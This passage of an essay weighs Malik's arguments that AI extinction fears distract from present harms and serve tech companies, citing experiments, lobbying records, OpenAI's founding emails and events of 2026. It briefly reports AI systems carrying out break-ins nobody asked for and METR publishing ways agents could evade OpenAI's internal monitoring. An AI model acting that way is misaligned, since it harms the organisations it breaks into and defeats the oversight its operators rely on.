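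Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

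The items about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
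|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the claim but falls just short of significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the figure was slightly positive. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

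This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. It is weaker evidence against Malik, who was writing about public debate. Survey respondents can give every danger the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The experiments did not measure news coverage, funding or lawmaking, where one concern is most likely to push out another. Hoes drew a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

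Grunewald looked at these other areas in 2023, examining new policies, Google searches and grants to organisations that work on present harms. He found little sign that the attention to extinction had reduced any of them, except possibly searches about copyright. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, so interest in present harms could have grown less than it would have without the attention to extinction. He was also writing only months after the warnings, and funders and legislators move slowly.

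Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, drawing on Grunewald's work and adding examples from lawmaking. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge, but readers can check the examples.

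The same paper also contains material for a better version of the claim. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk. They also report that Newsom objected to the vetoed bill because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems, which could be just as disruptive. This objection fits Reid's case, since a law written for the most powerful models would not have covered the program that matched his face. If legislators pass only such laws, people like him will go unprotected however much the public worries about bias.

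Warnings about extinction haven't stopped legislators from acting on police use of facial recognition, the harm Malik cares most about. Indiana has barred police from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the software at all, and in November 2026 legislators in New Jersey were considering limits on face matches in arrest warrants. These examples don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

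Talk of extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and found that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. This gives campaigners who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

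The two concerns can also call for the same measures. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that regulating present harms may reduce existential risk too, and the break-ins of 2026 illustrate this. Real organisations had intruders in their systems, and at least one lost data, so these were present harms. AI systems also did this damage without anyone asking for it, which is what people who warn of extinction fear on a much larger scale. Isolating the tests properly, letting outsiders investigate and making the company answer for the results would help with both concerns.

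## Who gains from fear of AI

Malik's third claim is that fear of AI serves the powerful, above all the technology companies. The claim is about motives and effects, so evidence of how capable the machines are can't settle it. Executives' private messages to one another and their requests to legislators are better evidence.

### Building what one fears

In June 2023 Malik wrote that vanity and profit lead executives to keep building products they call deadly. That November he added a psychological explanation, writing that the industry's leaders combine "unrestrained self-regard" with pessimism about everyone else. He quoted Altman telling the *New Yorker* about his guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and the land at Big Sur he could fly to. This fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are salesmanship, because a man who stockpiles such supplies probably means what he says about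 catastrophe.

Competition explains the behaviour better. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI did not exist yet, so it had nothing to sell. But Altman was courting a rich man known to fear AI, so he wasn't disinterested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a similar reason in public, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back may leave AI to authoritarian powers.

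If each company would stop only when the others did, its leaders could sensibly keep building while asking for a law to stop everyone. Malik compares them to an addict who begs for enforced rehab. The comparison is fair, but their position need not be dishonest. Competition doesn't excuse them, though, because each company's work gives the others a reason to continue. OpenAI was founded partly to get ahead of Google, and it became another rival for Google to beat.

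Profit also can't explain why people with nothing to sell signed the extinction statement. Besides Bengio and Hinton, the signatories included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that no other human activity was as dangerous. Timandra Harkness reported his resignation in UnHerd (2026). She doubted that even a superintelligent machine could kill everyone and argued, much as Malik does, that responsibility will lie with the humans who set it in motion.

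In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes a sharper complaint about executives. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf compares what Amodei fears with what Amodei is willing to give up, without having to guess about vanity.

Some evidence suggests that warnings at least don't hurt share sales. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, proposing legal limits on AI development and announcing a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not take the slowdown as bad news.

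### Hype and DeepSeek

By February 2025 Malik was arguing that grand promises about AI reflected the companies' needs more than the technology's abilities. Hype brought them billions of dollars and political influence, including a seat at the presidential inauguration. DeepSeek threatened this because its cheap model was also free to use and open for others to build on, so investors had less reason to pay for expensive ones.

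The fright did not last. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026. Valuations depend on expectations about the future, so this figure could reflect a good deal of hype. Profits are harder to attribute to hype, and Karpf notes that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a row by September, although *Fortune* reported an operating loss for the next quarter.

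Malik was writing here about promises, not warnings. Warnings could help the large companies most when they concern open models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A law that addressed this worry would restrict firms like DeepSeek most and spare companies that keep their models on their own servers. Malik complained that American firms were putting up barriers to competitors, but he did not connect this to warnings about open models. The advocates may still be right about the risk, since a rule can protect both the public and an established company.

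### Whose values

In November 2023, Malik asked whose values AI should be aligned with, which is also a question about power. He gave the example of Britain's Online Safety Act. Some people think protection from hatred and online harm matters more than free speech and privacy, while others fear the law because it puts protection first. He added that many attempts to regulate disinformation give technology companies more power to police the public. A company that aligns a chatbot has to take sides in disputes like these without being elected to do so.

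Malik also argues that biased algorithms are already aligned with human values, but this confuses what people value with what they have done. Amazon built an experimental recruiting program and trained it on past applications, most of them from men. It learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. The definition of alignment that Malik quoted also requires that AI "follows human intent", and the program failed that part because it copied the company's history instead of doing what its engineers intended.

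This reply leaves open the question of who decides, and better alignment makes that question more pressing. A system that did exactly what its makers wanted would give them more power, which is what Malik objects to. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman conceded in November 2026 that alignment would not be enough, but their concern was whether anyone could control AI, rather than who would. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

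### The Egbert manoeuvre

Malik's March 2024 argument begins with H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which imagines atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. A world war destroys more than 200 cities, and the surviving leaders meet in the mountains to form a world government. On the way there, King Egbert of England explains the plan to his adviser, Firmin, who asks whether there will be any election. Egbert sees no need for one, saying that "the governed will show their consent by silence."

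Malik reads this as a benign dictatorship, imagined by a novelist who thought the common man "a violent fool in social and public affairs". He finds the same disdain in Richard Dawkins, who thought it unfair to leave the Brexit decision to "unqualified simpletons". This is why leaving a dangerous technology to a select few is called the "Egbert manoeuvre".

The novel fits Malik's argument even better than his summary of it shows. One of Egbert's first proposals is to seize every atom of Carolinum, the element in the bombs, and every plant that makes it. The new government later gives all adults a vote, but an elected member who asks how to introduce a bill learns that no one introduces bills.

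However, Egbert is not exaggerating, because the bombs have already fallen. He also gives up his crown, whereas no AI executive has offered to give up their company. Secrecy about a dangerous technology is not undemocratic in itself, since few democrats want governments to publish the designs of nuclear warheads. Egbert's government is objectionable because it answers to nobody, which would be wrong whether the bombs were real or imaginary. Showing that someone uses a danger to avoid accountability therefore doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated.

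Malik took his modern example from OpenAI. In 2015 Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Levy asked whether sharing the technology might help Dr Evil, and Altman replied that Dr Evil would gain more if only a few people controlled it. In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit by publishing emails that showed a different view. In January 2016, weeks after the founding, an unnamed correspondent had warned Musk that giving AI away could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, largely agreed. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed in his reply.

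Malik concluded that all the board members had agreed from the beginning that OpenAI could not be open, and that fear had become "the cover for creating a shield from scrutiny". The emails show only Sutskever and Musk agreeing, with Altman and Brockman copied in. The fear also seems to have been real, since Sutskever gave danger as his reason in private, to colleagues he had no need to fool. Malik left out a more damaging remark by Sutskever, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". But the founders did not mean to hide the plan altogether. Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that it might eventually be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it.

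Malik also quoted Sutskever's later defence of secrecy, that people could use the models "to cause a great deal of harm". Sutskever was speaking to *The Verge* about GPT-4 in March 2023, and in the same answer he said competition was the more important reason at that point. His full answer makes the secrecy look more commercial than Malik's quotation does. But it also makes fear look less like a cover for commercial motives, because people don't usually volunteer a motive they are trying to hide.

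Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026. After a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, OPB reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. That fits Malik's view of the case as a power struggle that would do little for accountability, although the case did make many more of the founders' emails public.

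### What the companies asked for

When OpenAI wanted lighter rules in Europe, it argued that its product was fairly safe, the opposite of the tactic Malik describes, in which companies use fear to escape scrutiny. According to documents that *Time* obtained, it told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI has also talked about danger in general while resisting particular rules. In May 2023 Altman told American senators that the government should license the most powerful models, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic, having won amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in 2025 it backed a lighter successor, which Newsom signed. That same year OpenAI's Brockman put money into Leading the Future, a campaign fund set up to fight strict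 AI laws.

His description fits some events of 2026 better. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. A private company thus decided who could use it to defend themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, so Anthropic had not invented the danger. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

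The restrictions on cryptography may last longer. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, according to VandeHei and Allen, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to their cryptography findings. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted further work left to a small team coordinating with the agency, which is close to Malik's "select few". Security researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until someone fixes it. But new encryption standards take years to adopt, so a few people could keep this knowledge to themselves for a long time, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether the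 secrecy was still necessary.

The accusation closest to Malik's comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of official approval. When Amodei proposed his legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't.

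The point about costs is sound, and a law could address it by exempting small models. But Sacks is an odd ally for Malik. Investors in young AI companies gain if legislators dismiss the fear, so the question of who benefits applies to them too. Malik wants people to use regulation to "collectively shape our relationship to AI". That is closer to the view of Noah (2026) in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, who wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

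Other events of 2026 count against Malik's argument. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Many presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. Amodei (2026) went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training and releases. An executive trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to offer officials the power to stop his main product.

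Amodei might still ask for a law if he expected lawmakers to refuse it, since asking carries little risk while nobody is writing one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Washington had shown little interest in his first essay, and VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws eleven weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary actions are therefore better evidence than his calls for a law. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but Parekh points out that the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days.

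The companies have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's, and OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups. Karpf had objected to this idea in September, arguing that bank supervisors work inside banks because governments put them there, while guests at an AI company depend on its goodwill and may want a job there. He compared the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Amodei answers part of this objection in his second essay by asking Congress to make such evaluators compulsory. METR has also been willing to embarrass the companies. In October it published several ways AI agents could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is more scrutiny than one would expect from Malik's account, although the companies can still end it.

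Fear has also led to proposals that would end much of the companies' business. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, according to UnHerd. These elected politicians are trying to bring AI under democratic control because they are afraid of it, the reverse of the Egbert manoeuvre. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the phrase and argues for pausing as soon as possible, then negotiating with China. Malik could fairly say that executives stop endorsing the fear when acting on it would close their companies.

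### Whose panic it would be

Public worry about AI has some of the marks of a moral panic, leaving aside whether it is disproportionate. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August, according to the Pew Research Center. In a YouGov poll of April 2023, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. There is also a fair degree of consensus, including among specialists, judging by the November 2026 survey of AI researchers.

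Concern about AI showed the volatility of a moral panic only at the start. It jumped suddenly in 2023, but Pew's figure was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, whereas the typical panic fades. Pew's question covers every worry about AI, so fear of extinction could have followed a different trend.

The pattern of hostility fits Malik's account worst. In Cohen's study, respectable people turned on teenagers, who had little power to answer back. In 2026, much of the anger fell on the executives who had raised the alarm. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw the executives as a political liability. If the executives spread fear to gain influence, it has worked poorly in Washington.

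Goode and Ben-Yehuda also offered three models of where a panic comes from. In the grassroots model, the public is already anxious, and politicians and the press express that anxiety. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group deliberately stirs up fear of something it knows is fairly harmless, to distract from problems whose solution would threaten its interests. Their example was the Marxist account by Stuart Hall and colleagues of the British panic over mugging in the 1970s. In the interest-group model, organisations such as police forces, professions or campaigns promote a fear that they may sincerely hold and also benefit from.

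Malik's account fits the elite-engineered model best. He wrote that for those with power "it makes sense to project problems as technological rather than social", and to place them in the future. But in that model the elite knows the danger is slight, and Malik himself described executives full of dread. The evidence fits the interest-group model better, because companies, their employees, campaigners and politicians all promote the fear, many apparently sincerely, and want different laws.

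In December 2025 James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, made a case much like Malik's, but harsher, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls the shift of attention from present harms to future ones "neither accidental nor benign", which fits the elite-engineered model. He also traces the fear back to Cold War strategists, internet rationalists and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and has paid for much research on AI risk. This history explains how the fear spread before the companies had products to sell, which Malik's columns leave out, but it points to an interest group with beliefs of its own.

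O'Sullivan is also more specific about what democratic control would involve. He suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses of AI such as predictive policing, and public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources. He would also consider requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, which many people who fear extinction also want. None of these proposals depends on whether superintelligence arrives, so AI's progress since 2023 weakens them less than it weakens Malik's argument that the machines are too limited to fear.
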